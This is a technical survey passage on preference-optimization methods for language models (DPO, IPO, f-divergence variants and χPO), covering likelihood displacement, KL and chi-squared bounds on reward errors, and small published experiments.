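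The most worrying result comes from safety training, where Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and refusals ranked above compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so this wasn't the usual tradeoff between helpfulness and safety. Unfamiliar text can't explain the drop either, because the models wrote the training responses themselves.

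Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose less. The CHES filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. Developers may therefore be able to avoid the worst displacement by choosing clearer comparisons, though they would have to discard most of their data.

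Huang and colleagues give an example in which displacement comes from a wrong guess about unseen responses. The reference policy produces an ordinary response 50% of the time, a poor one 40%, and each of two rare ones 5%. The policy class can express only two reward functions. Both assign 0.5 to the ordinary response and 0 to the poor one, but one assigns 1 to the first rare response and 0 to the second, while the other does the reverse. With ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the two reward functions then fit equally well. If training selects the wrong one and β is 0.1, the policy produces the worthless rare response 94% of the time. The ordinary response falls from 50% to 6%, even though people tend to prefer it to the only alternative in the data.

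### How displacement develops during training

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 track these probabilities during training. In *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025), a small network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Each prompt had a different preferred response, four other responses were always rejected, and the remaining two never appeared in the data. At first the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. Later the preferred responses also became less likely, and the probability moved to the two unseen responses.

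Yan and colleagues attribute the reversal to rejected responses becoming extremely unlikely. The gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is larger than the gradient with respect to the preferred response's probability by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l), which grows without bound as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Training then does little except suppress rejected responses. The gradients with respect to log-probability are always equal in size, however, so the explanation depends on how the network's parameters relate changes in probability to changes in log-probability. Displacement was milder when the rejected responses started out fairly likely, probably because their probabilities took longer to approach zero.

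A related explanation is the squeezing effect, which *MaPPO* (2025) describes as a flow of probability from all other responses to the most likely one. Lowering a rejected token's logit by gradient descent also raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. If the rejected token was already rare, lowering its logit frees almost no probability, so the most likely token's gain must come from the other tokens. The update that raises the preferred token's logit cancels these side effects when each response is a single token. The cancellation is incomplete in longer responses, where the preferred and rejected tokens follow different text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the effect grows as training makes the rejected response less likely, and that the preferred response's probability eventually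 falls.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observed the same patterns in a 410-million-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. Preferred and rejected responses both became less likely while the gap between them improved, and responses that were already improbable lost the most.

### Why some decline is normal

A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a mistake. In the three-response example used to introduce the tilting formula, the rewards of A, B and C were 1, 0 and 2. If the data compare only A with B, A is the preferred response, but the optimal policy still lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.433. This happens because C has a higher reward, and the probability it gains has to come from the other responses.

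A more general argument applies when developers train the reference on the preferred responses, as they often do. Those responses then look roughly like samples from π_ref, and the average log-ratio over samples from π_ref is −KL(π_ref‖π). This is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy changes. Preferred responses should therefore become less likely on average, even in a successful run. Individual responses can still become more likely, and the argument is weaker when the preferred responses come from a different model.

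*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested whether the decline does harm. As the preferred responses became less likely, the policies' win rates first rose and then fell. Razin and colleagues agree that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well. Their refusal experiment was unusual because the obvious alternative to a refusal was a harmful answer.

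The decline is therefore a poor warning sign on its own. It matters whether the probability goes to something like C or to gibberish, but the DPO loss can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires sampling from the policy and judging the results.

### Stopping as the effective restraint

If the loss is lowest at an infinite gap, the gap in a trained model is finite only because training stopped or the gradient became too small, unless other comparisons counteract it. For a single pair with a large gap, the gradient is roughly proportional to β·exp(−β·gap), so the gap grows only as the logarithm of training time. At β = 0.1, each further 10 nats takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the previous 10. This slowdown provides much of the restraint that people usually credit to the KL penalty.

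Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes the point precise. Suppose that training on a pair effectively ends when the gradient with respect to its gap falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for the combined effect of noise, a shrinking learning rate and a limited number of steps. The gap at that point is

gap = (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1)

This holds for β above 2τ. With τ = 0.001, a β of 0.5 gives a gap of 12 nats, 0.1 gives 46 nats and 0.01 gives 220 nats. The usual view that a smaller β lets the policy move further is right only until β falls to about 4.6τ, where the gap peaks. Below that the gap shrinks, reaching zero at β = 0.002. This happens because the gradient at the start of training is proportional to β, so when β is tiny the policy never starts to move.

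Kruzhilov checked this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the smallest values of β the policy barely moved. The formula predicted the shape of the curve well, although one of the fits also needed a free scale factor. These values of β are far below the usual 0.1, and common optimizers such as AdamW partly hide the effect by adjusting their step sizes. At normal settings, raising β still keeps the policy closer to the reference, but the distance also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

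Gao and colleagues found that the explicit KL penalty in RLHF acted much like early stopping, but the penalty also gives the objective a finite optimum when the rewards are finite. Training for longer only brings the policy closer to that optimum. DPO's objective has no finite optimum when the labels are unanimous. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to curb the resulting overfitting, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that some policies were at their best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

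The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop, because it depends only on β times the gap. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. Developers can measure the divergence by sampling responses from the policy during training and comparing their probabilities with the reference's. This requires some of the text generation that DPO was meant to avoid, but it takes much less compute than training on the samples.

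## Identity preference optimization: bounding the reward

DPO has no finite optimum when every label for a pair agrees. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in October 2023, avoids this by rewarding a response according to how often people prefer it. This reward is bounded because people can't prefer a response more than 100% of the time.

### A family of objectives

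IPO belongs to a family of methods that Azar and colleagues call ΨPO. Each method compares the policy's responses with opponents drawn from a fixed distribution μ, usually the model that wrote the responses in the dataset. If p(y beats y′) is the probability that a person prefers y to y′, the objective is

maximize E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − τ·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is sampled from the policy and y′ from μ. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and τ sets the strength of the KL regularization, as β does in RLHF and DPO.

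Under the Bradley–Terry model, setting Ψ to the log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), gives the objective that RLHF and DPO share. The log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ drawn from μ leaves r(y) minus the average reward of μ, which is a constant and doesn't affect the optimal policy.

Log-odds are problematic because they rise very steeply near certainty. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO sets Ψ to the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so the first change adds 0.009 to Ψ and the second adds 0.41. The drawback is that IPO hardly distinguishes a response that people nearly always prefer from one they always prefer.

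### The optimum

With this choice, a response's reward is its win rate against μ, written p(y beats μ). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the special case in which μ is the reference policy itself. The win rate doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so the tilting formula applies:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(p(y beats μ)/τ) / Z

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to π_ref's differs between any two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). Setting the reward's range R to 1 in the earlier KL bounds limits the optimal policy's divergence to the smaller of 1/τ and 1/(8τ²). This limit is 0.125 nats when τ is 1 and 10 nats when τ is 0.1. It depends only on the penalty coefficient τ, and heavy-tailed errors are impossible.

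The table returns to the three-response example, with the reference policy as the opponent.

| Response | Reward | π_ref | Win rate | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.25 | RLHF, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 52% | 0.506 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 31% | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.096 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 73% | 0.249 | 0.422 | 0.471 |

IPO at τ = 0.25 comes close to RLHF at β = 1 because the logistic function has a slope of ¼ at its center, so for responses of similar quality, a reward difference of 1 changes the win rate by about 0.25. Using the same coefficient for IPO and DPO therefore regularizes IPO about four times as strongly, which makes it look more conservative than it has to be.

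### The loss

One could optimize IPO's objective with reinforcement learning and a model that predicts win rates. Azar and colleagues wanted to train directly on comparisons instead. As before, the gap between two responses is the difference between their log-ratios to the reference. At the optimum it is

gap(y, y′) = [p(y beats μ) − p(y′ beats μ)] / τ

Z has canceled, as it does in DPO. A squared loss could train the policy to match these gaps, but nobody knows the win rates, and estimating them would take many comparisons per response. Azar and colleagues prove that one label per pair is enough. Let I be 1 if y won its comparison with y′ and 0 if it lost. The loss

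E[(gap(y, y′) − I/τ)²]

has the same minimum. Expanding the square shows why. The label matters only where it multiplies the gap, and the gap is a term for y minus a term for y′. In the first product, averaging I over opponents gives y's win rate. In the second, it gives one minus the win rate of y′. The proof requires both responses to be independent draws from μ.

Each comparison enters this loss in both orders. With the winner first, the target is 1/τ, and with the loser first, it is 0. Averaging the two squares gives, apart from a constant,

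L = E[(gap − 1/(2τ))²]

where the gap is now the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. The loss for a pair is 25 at the start of training, 0 at a gap of 5, and 25 again at a gap of 10. DPO's loss at β = 0.1 would fall from 0.69 to 0.47 to 0.31 over the same range and keep falling.

The code for *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent loss that amounts to τ·gap² − gap. The −gap term pushes the gap up with constant force, as unlikelihood training does, while the τ·gap² term pulls it back harder as it grows.

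Conflicting labels for a pair push the gap in opposite directions, so the best gap is smaller than when all labels agree. If a share q of people prefer the winner and neither response appears in any other comparison, the best gap is (2q − 1)/(2τ). The table compares this with DPO at a coefficient of 4τ, chosen so that the two methods give nearly the same gap when q is close to 1/2.

| Share preferring the winner | DPO gap, β = 0.4 | IPO gap, τ = 0.1 |
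|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 17.3 | 5.0 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

### The bandit examples

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small problems with no prompt and a short list of responses, starting from a uniform reference. In the simplest, people always prefer A to B. The next is the three-response dataset from the previous section, in which A beat both of the others and B beat C. DPO always chooses A in both cases. The closed form gives IPO's solutions:

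| τ | A, two responses | A, three responses | B, three responses | C, three responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 56.3% | 28.9% | 14.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

IPO can still produce a nearly deterministic policy, but only if the developer chooses a small τ. The gap for a pair can exceed its target, up to a ceiling of 1/τ, which is 10 nats at τ = 0.1. In the three-response case at that τ, each pair has a target of 5 nats, but the three targets conflict because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The best compromise is a gap of 6.7 nats between A and C and 3.3 nats for each of the other pairs.

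A larger example is closer to what happens with text. It has 1,000 responses and a dataset of 1,000 random comparisons. People are indifferent among all the responses, so the policy should stay at the reference. By chance, about 230 responses lose every comparison they appear in, and about as many win every one. DPO pushed some probabilities down to e^(−57), and τ had little effect on it, whereas IPO stayed nearly uniform when τ was large. At small τ, both methods fitted the noise. With 100 responses and more data, both approached the right answer, but IPO needed only a fraction of the comparisons that DPO did.

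Two of the paper's other examples are less convincing. One is meant to show that DPO eliminates a response that never wins, while IPO only makes it less likely. However, in the printed dataset A beats B once, B beats A once, and C is never compared with anything, so neither loss would change the policy. The claim does hold if C loses one comparison to A, because DPO then drives C's probability to zero and IPO at τ = 1 leaves it at 23%.

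The other example has a cycle among three responses, plus a fourth that beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favors the fourth, while DPO favors a response that beats one rival 99% of the time. If all pairs are equally common in the data, DPO's best fit matches each response's average win rate. Responses with higher win rates then get higher implicit rewards, so DPO's optimum also ranks the fourth response first. The reported difference must therefore come from the particular sample or the training.

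The same reasoning applies to any μ that covers all the responses. Given exact preferences, DPO and IPO rank responses identically relative to the reference and differ only in the size of the gaps between responses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits IPO with allowing for non-transitive preferences. IPO doesn't assume that preferences are transitive, but it still reduces each response to a single score.

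### A gap is not a probability

The cap on KL divergence applies to the policy that optimizes IPO's objective. Azar and colleagues prove that this policy is the loss's only solution if μ and the reference can produce exactly the same responses. Their proof also concerns the loss averaged over μ, not over a finite dataset, which omits nearly all of those responses.

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that IPO controls only the ratio of two probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Suppose that at τ = 0.1 the winner's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the loser's by 15. The gap equals its target of 5, so the loss is zero, yet the policy has become 22,000 times less likely to give the preferred response. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. IPO stops widening the gap once it reaches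 the target, which should limit the damage, but as in DPO, nothing in the loss determines where the lost probability goes. Song and colleagues prove that when the data don't cover every response, a policy can minimize IPO's loss and still have a KL-penalized objective of minus infinity.

Jiang and colleagues propose a new loss with an extra term that raises the probability of the text used to train the reference. Up to a constant, this term penalizes the forward KL, which only partly solves the problem. In the earlier example of a policy that writes the same piece of gibberish half the time, the reverse KL was about 13 nats, but the forward KL is only about 0.69 nats, however strange the gibberish is. The new term therefore limits how much probability moves away from familiar text but barely affects where that probability goes.

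### When the reference prefers the worse response

A finite target can also be too small to reverse the reference's preference. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the reference favors the worse response by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still favors that response. At τ = 0.1, if the reference favors the worse response by 8 nats, the zero-loss policy favors it by 3 nats, or about 20 to 1.

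Large biases of this kind are common, partly because longer responses are usually less probable. DPO has trouble with them in practice too. One 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when its validation loss was lowest.

One suggestion is to use a larger target, and another is to vary the target with the reference's bias on each pair. Both weaken the restraint that keeps the policy close to the reference. Lowering τ to 0.02 raises the target to 25 nats, but the cap on the optimal policy's KL divergence also rises, from 10 nats to 50. If the target fully offsets the reference's bias on a pair, the reference drops out of the loss for that pair.

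This probably isn't a fault, since the optimal RLHF policy also leaves some of the reference's strong preferences in place. Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. A policy might rank two long responses wrongly and never generate either.

### The choice of opponents

IPO's optimum depends on μ even with unlimited data, because its reward is a win rate against opponents drawn from μ. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. If the opponents' rewards are halfway between the two, A wins 62% of the time and B 38%, so at τ = 0.1 the gap is 2.4 nats. If the opponents' rewards are 4 below B's, A wins 99.3% of the time and B 98.2%, so the gap is only 0.11 nats. DPO's optimum doesn't depend on μ, so its gap at β = 0.1 is 10 nats in both cases.

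In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that under Bradley–Terry preferences, and some more general ones, μ changes the sizes of the gaps but never the order of the responses. Under certain conditions, sampling more heavily from the better responses widens the gaps between them.

With other preferences, μ can change the order. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 90%. A beats both of the others, but against uniform opponents its win rate is 57% and B's is 60%, because B beats C so often. If the opponents are 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, A leads 54% to 48%. Whenever one response beats all the others, some μ ranks it first, and that μ can be a fairly natural one that favors good responses. But no single μ does this for every set of preferences, so finding a suitable one requires some knowledge of the preferences.

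Calandriello and colleagues offer a different reply, which is to make the current policy its own opponent. In their online IPO, the policy writes both responses during training and a separate preference model labels them. If training settles, the resulting policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y beats π)/τ)

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, with a KL penalty on each, and try to beat the other's responses. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The solution no longer depends on who wrote the responses in an old dataset, and a response that becomes more probable soon appears in the comparisons.

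In a summarization test with a 770-million-parameter policy and a language model as judge, online IPO's summaries were rated better than online DPO's 61% of the time. Online IPO needs a trained preference model, so it loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive. A variant called IPO-MD samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* uses a version of it.

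### Repeated rounds

Training could stop at the equilibrium but might not reach it. Chen, He and colleagues study a model in which developers train a policy to IPO's optimum, use it to write responses for the next round of comparisons, and repeat. The developers may also update the reference policy each round.

In one round of IPO, two responses' log-ratios to the reference can differ by at most 1/τ. With a fixed reference, this cap stays the same however many rounds there are. If the latest policy becomes the new reference every round, the log-ratios to the original reference can differ by up to 10/τ after ten rounds. As the rounds continue, the policy collapses onto the single best response if preferences are consistent enough, as they are under the Bradley–Terry model with distinct rewards. A partial update also loosens the cap. If the new reference is a geometric mixture with weight α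 on the latest policy and 1 − α on the original reference, the limit becomes 1/(τ(1 − α)), which is ten times the single-round cap when α is 0.9.

A fixed reference doesn't prevent every problem. Suppose preferences form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, with each response beating the next 75% of the time. If all comparisons come from the latest policy and τ is 0.1, the policy circles around the equilibrium and never settles. For a fixed reference, the condition for this is

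a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

where a is the margin of preference over 50% (0.25 here) and λ is the share of responses sampled from the latest policy. The left side is 2.08 when λ is 1. Drawing half the responses from a fixed source lowers it to 0.52, so the condition no longer holds. A larger τ also helps.

Chen, He and colleagues checked these results in simulations based on human ratings of language-model responses. They built 118 sets of cyclic preferences and 4,924 consistent sets, each over four responses, and ran 3,000 rounds on each. Using the latest policy more often or lowering τ generally increased oscillation in the cyclic sets and concentration in the consistent ones. The simulations applied IPO's formula directly and trained no language models. DPO behaved similarly, so bounding the reward does not cause or eliminate this feedback.

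## Replacing KL with other f-divergences

IPO keeps the KL penalty and bounds the reward. One can instead keep the Bradley–Terry reward and change the penalty. Most of the alternatives are f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). An f-divergence averages some function of z over the reference's responses:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[f(z)]

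The function f must be convex, with f(1) = 0 so that identical policies have zero divergence. Choosing f(z) = z·log z gives KL(π‖π_ref), −log z gives the forward KL, and (z − 1)²/2 gives the chi-squared divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also an f-divergence, and it sums the KL divergences of the two policies from their average.

### From a divergence to a loss

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to this family. Their rule for the reward follows from asking when a policy can no longer improve. Suppose a policy moves a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. For each unit moved, expected reward changes by r(A) − r(B), and the penalty changes by β·[f′(z_A) − f′(z_B)], where f′ is the derivative of f. At the optimum the two changes must be equal, because otherwise a move in one direction or the other would help. So r − β·f′(z)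 is the same for every response to a prompt:

r(x,y) = β·f′(z) + λ(x)

The constant λ(x) cancels in a comparison, as β·log Z(x) does in DPO. This leaves the loss

L = −E[log σ(β·f′(z_w) − β·f′(z_l))]

For KL, f′(z) is log z + 1, and this is the DPO loss.

The argument fails for a response with zero probability, because the policy has none to take away from it. The formal optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, cover this case with an extra term:

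r(x,y) = β·f′(z) + λ(x) − α(x,y)

The term α(x,y) is zero for every response that the policy can produce, but it may be positive for others. It doesn't cancel because it varies between responses, and its size can't be determined from the policy.

Wang and colleagues remove α by requiring that f′ be undefined at zero. In their examples, f′(z) falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero, so raising a response's probability slightly above zero would reduce the penalty at an unlimited rate. The optimal policy therefore never gives a response zero probability, and α is always zero. Pipano and colleagues show that when f′ has a limit at zero, a DPO-style loss exists exactly when that limit is minus infinity, even for some functions that aren't convex.

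KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon pass this test. So do the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1, which lie between KL and forward KL. Total variation and chi-squared fail. With β = 0.5, the optimal chi-squared policy for the earlier three-response example gives A 43%, C 57% and B 0%. B's reward is 0, but any reward below 0.57 would lead to the same policy. Applying the formula anyway would put A's reward only 0.43 above B's, although the true difference is 1.

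### What each link function charges

Near z = 1, all the smooth f-divergences are approximately multiples of one another, so the choice of divergence matters mainly when the ratio is far from 1. The table shows how much a response's reward must rise to increase its ratio from 1 to 100, and how much it must fall to reduce the ratio from 1 to 1/100, if λ stays fixed.

| Divergence | Link function | Rise needed for z = 100 | Fall needed for z = 1/100 |
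|---|---|---|---|
| KL | log z | 4.6β | 4.6β |
| Forward KL | −1/z | 0.99β | 99β |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2z/(1 + z)) | 0.68β | 3.9β |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2 − 2/√z | 1.8β | 18β |
| Chi-squared plus KL | z + log z | 104β | 5.6β |

The middle column shows how well each penalty guards against rare responses with mistakenly high scores. Suppose the reference model generates a particular gibberish response once in a trillion attempts, and a faulty reward scores it 1 unit above all other responses, which score equally. With β = 0.1, its link value must be 10 higher than the others'. Under KL, its probability rises by a factor of 22,000, but is still only about 2 in 100 million. Under chi-squared plus KL, it rises by a factor of only about 9.

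Forward KL fails badly here, giving the gibberish more than 90% of the probability however rare it was to begin with. Its link function, −1/z, is always below zero, so the gibberish's link value can exceed the other responses' by 10 only if theirs are below −10. Their ratios must then be below 1/10, so together they keep less than 10% of the probability. The Jensen–Shannon link never exceeds log 2, and the same reasoning gives the gibberish more than 99.99%.

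The last column points the other way. Forward KL makes it very expensive to abandon anything the reference produces, which should preserve variety.

### Reward against diversity

Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They measured how accurately it distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones, then sampled 25 responses to each test prompt to measure variety.

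| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 15.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 15.9% |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 19.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 20.6% |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 20.2% |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 21.0% |

KL had the highest accuracy and the least variety, while forward KL had the lowest accuracy and the most variety. Jensen–Shannon looks like a reasonable compromise, since its accuracy was only 0.4 points below KL's, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to KL's on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. However, the same β regularizes more strongly under some divergences than others, so part of the tradeoff may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its shape.

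On the film-review task from the original DPO paper, KL again produced the least varied text and forward KL the most varied. The DPO variants also achieved higher reward than PPO at a given divergence, even though PPO trained on the true reward.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a small divergence limits how much training can worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For KL, the calibration error can rise by at most 2·√(2·KL). Since that error never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only when the KL is below 1/8 of a nat, far less than typical training produces. In their experiments, calibration worsened during training, but less so with a larger β.

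None of these measurements shows which divergence protects best against a faulty reward. The gibberish calculation suggests that forward KL and Jensen–Shannon protect less well than KL, regardless of their effect on variety.

### χPO and the chi-squared budget

Huang and colleagues chose their divergence specifically to resist reward errors. Their method, χPO, uses the DPO loss with the logarithm replaced by

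φ(z) = z + log z

This is the link function for chi-squared plus KL. The z term comes from the chi-squared divergence and provides the protection. The logarithm is needed because chi-squared alone fails the condition at zero. Its weight can be very small, since Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for z + γ·log z with any γ in (0, 1].

χPO also clips the difference between two implicit rewards to between −2R and 2R, where R is the assumed range of the true reward. A pair that reaches the limit stops influencing training, so unanimous labels can't widen the gap forever as they do in DPO.

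The case for chi-squared rests on a budget like the one for KL, which limits the average error a policy can exploit to σ·√(2·KL). The trouble with that budget was σ, the sub-Gaussian parameter, which depends on rare errors that samples usually miss. Let e be the reward error, and suppose that under the reference it has mean zero and standard deviation s. Then

E_π[e] = E_ref[z·e] = E_ref[(z − 1)·e] ≤ √(E_ref[(z − 1)²] · E_ref[e²]) = s·√(2·D_χ²)

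The first step rewrites an average over the policy as a weighted average over the reference. The second uses the zero mean, and the third applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Huang and colleagues prove a version for differences between rewards, which are all we can measure from comparisons.

The new bound uses an ordinary standard deviation, s, in place of σ. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one response in a million by 100, s is 0.1. A policy that gives that response half the time has a KL divergence of only 6.2 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 125,000. The bound on its average error is therefore 0.1 × √(2 × 125,000) = 50, which equals the actual error. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to 50 would keep the response's probability to about 1% and the average error to about 1.

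Subtracting the divergence from the reward turns this budget into a safeguard. For any β,

s·√(2·D_χ²) ≤ β·D_χ² + s²/(2β)

So any policy's expected score minus β·D_χ² can exceed its true reward by at most s²/(2β), which is 0.05 when s and β are both 0.1. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this approach pessimism. It means judging each policy by a cautious estimate of its reward, with a larger deduction where the data provide less information.

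A KL penalty satisfies the same inequality with σ² in place of s², so it is also pessimistic, but it needs a far larger β to be equally safe. Suppose a reward model is wrong by R on a single response that the reference produces with probability 1/n. Then s² is about R²/n, while σ² is about R²/(2·log n). If the number of comparisons grows from a thousand to a million and the error is confined to a correspondingly rarer response, s² falls by a factor of 1,000, while σ² falls only by half.

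The chi-squared term also limits how much the policy can raise any one response's probability. If rewards have range R, the optimal policy under χPO's penalty multiplies a response's reference probability by at most 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. When the ratio of policy probability to reference probability is small, the logarithm dominates χPO's link function, so χPO can suppress bad responses about as strongly as DPO.

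### Coverage guarantees

How much a policy can learn from a fixed dataset depends on coverage. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = 1 + 2·D_χ²

The reference has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 2 if the reference produces that response half the time, and 20 if the reference produces it 5% of the time.

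With a suitable β, χPO's true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount that grows with √(C/n), where C is that policy's own coefficient and n is the number of preference comparisons. This is a single-policy guarantee, so if the data cover some good policy well, χPO does nearly as well as that policy, even if the data cover other policies badly. With enough data, χPO also can't do much worse than the reference.

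DPO's guarantees depend instead on all-policy coverage, which is the largest coverage coefficient among all policies the network could represent. One poorly covered policy is enough to undermine these guarantees, because training might wrongly select it as the best.

χPO's guarantee has several conditions. The network must be able to represent the optimal policy, preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reference must have written the responses in the data. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is already 22,000 when R is 5, since near-certain preferences reveal little about the size of a reward difference. The best β depends on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose it from the data.

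The most demanding condition is that the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by at most V, for every policy under consideration. This caps every ratio at roughly V/β, even for responses outside the data. The χPO loss can't enforce this cap because, like the DPO loss, it depends only on the responses in the comparisons. Huang and colleagues point out that the optimal policy satisfies the condition, so one could in principle discard every policy that doesn't, but they concede that checking every pair of responses may be impractical.

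### The same mistake under two penalties

The earlier example with four responses shows how the penalties differ when the reward is wrong. Suppose again that ten comparisons include neither rare response, and that the learned reward is higher for the bad one than for the good one.

With β = 0.1, the two methods turn the same mistaken reward into very different policies:

| Response | True reward | Mistaken reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
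|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO performs far worse than the reference, while χPO improves on it despite the mistake. The ordinary response becomes more likely under χPO and much less likely under DPO.

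An explicit reward model would not have helped. If it could express only the same two reward functions and the same wrong one were chosen, the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective would also produce the bad response 93.7% of the time. The failure comes from combining a wrong reward with a KL penalty that is too weak. Huang and colleagues also analyze a version of RLHF with an explicit reward model and a chi-squared penalty. It achieves a similar single-policy guarantee without the limit V, because developers can clip an explicit reward directly.

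A larger β would improve DPO somewhat, with its true reward in this example peaking at about 0.34 when β is near 0.55. The difference between the methods grows with the number of comparisons if the rare responses become rarer at the same rate. With 1,000 comparisons and rare responses at 0.05% each, DPO with its best β falls 0.03 short of the reward for always giving the ordinary response, while χPO with β = 1/√1000 falls only 0.004 short. The chance of missing both rare responses is about 13%, about the same as with ten comparisons.

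If the guess is right, χPO would earn only 0.62 because of its caution, while DPO would earn 0.97. If right and wrong guesses are equally likely, DPO earns about 0.5 on average and χPO about 0.49. Pessimism protects against the bad outcome here but doesn't raise the average.

### Small experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using the model Pythia-1B. GPT-4o judged the generated summaries of 512 posts against the summaries in the dataset. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

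| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The striking result in the last row uses β = 0.005, a tenth of what Huang and colleagues consider standard. In the first row, a standard setup for DPO, the methods' results are too close to tell apart. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings, but only to a degree, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8.5 points between one pass and four.

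The experiments also departed from the theory. The full ratio z sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues searched over milder link functions. For all the runs at β = 0.005, they used z^(1/4) + 0.1·log z. The total penalty for raising a response's probability above its reference value is larger under this link function than under DPO's only once the probability has risen by a factor of about 6,000. The results therefore support penalizing extreme ratios heavily, but they are not a clean test of z + log z. DPO also had no comparable extra settings to tune.

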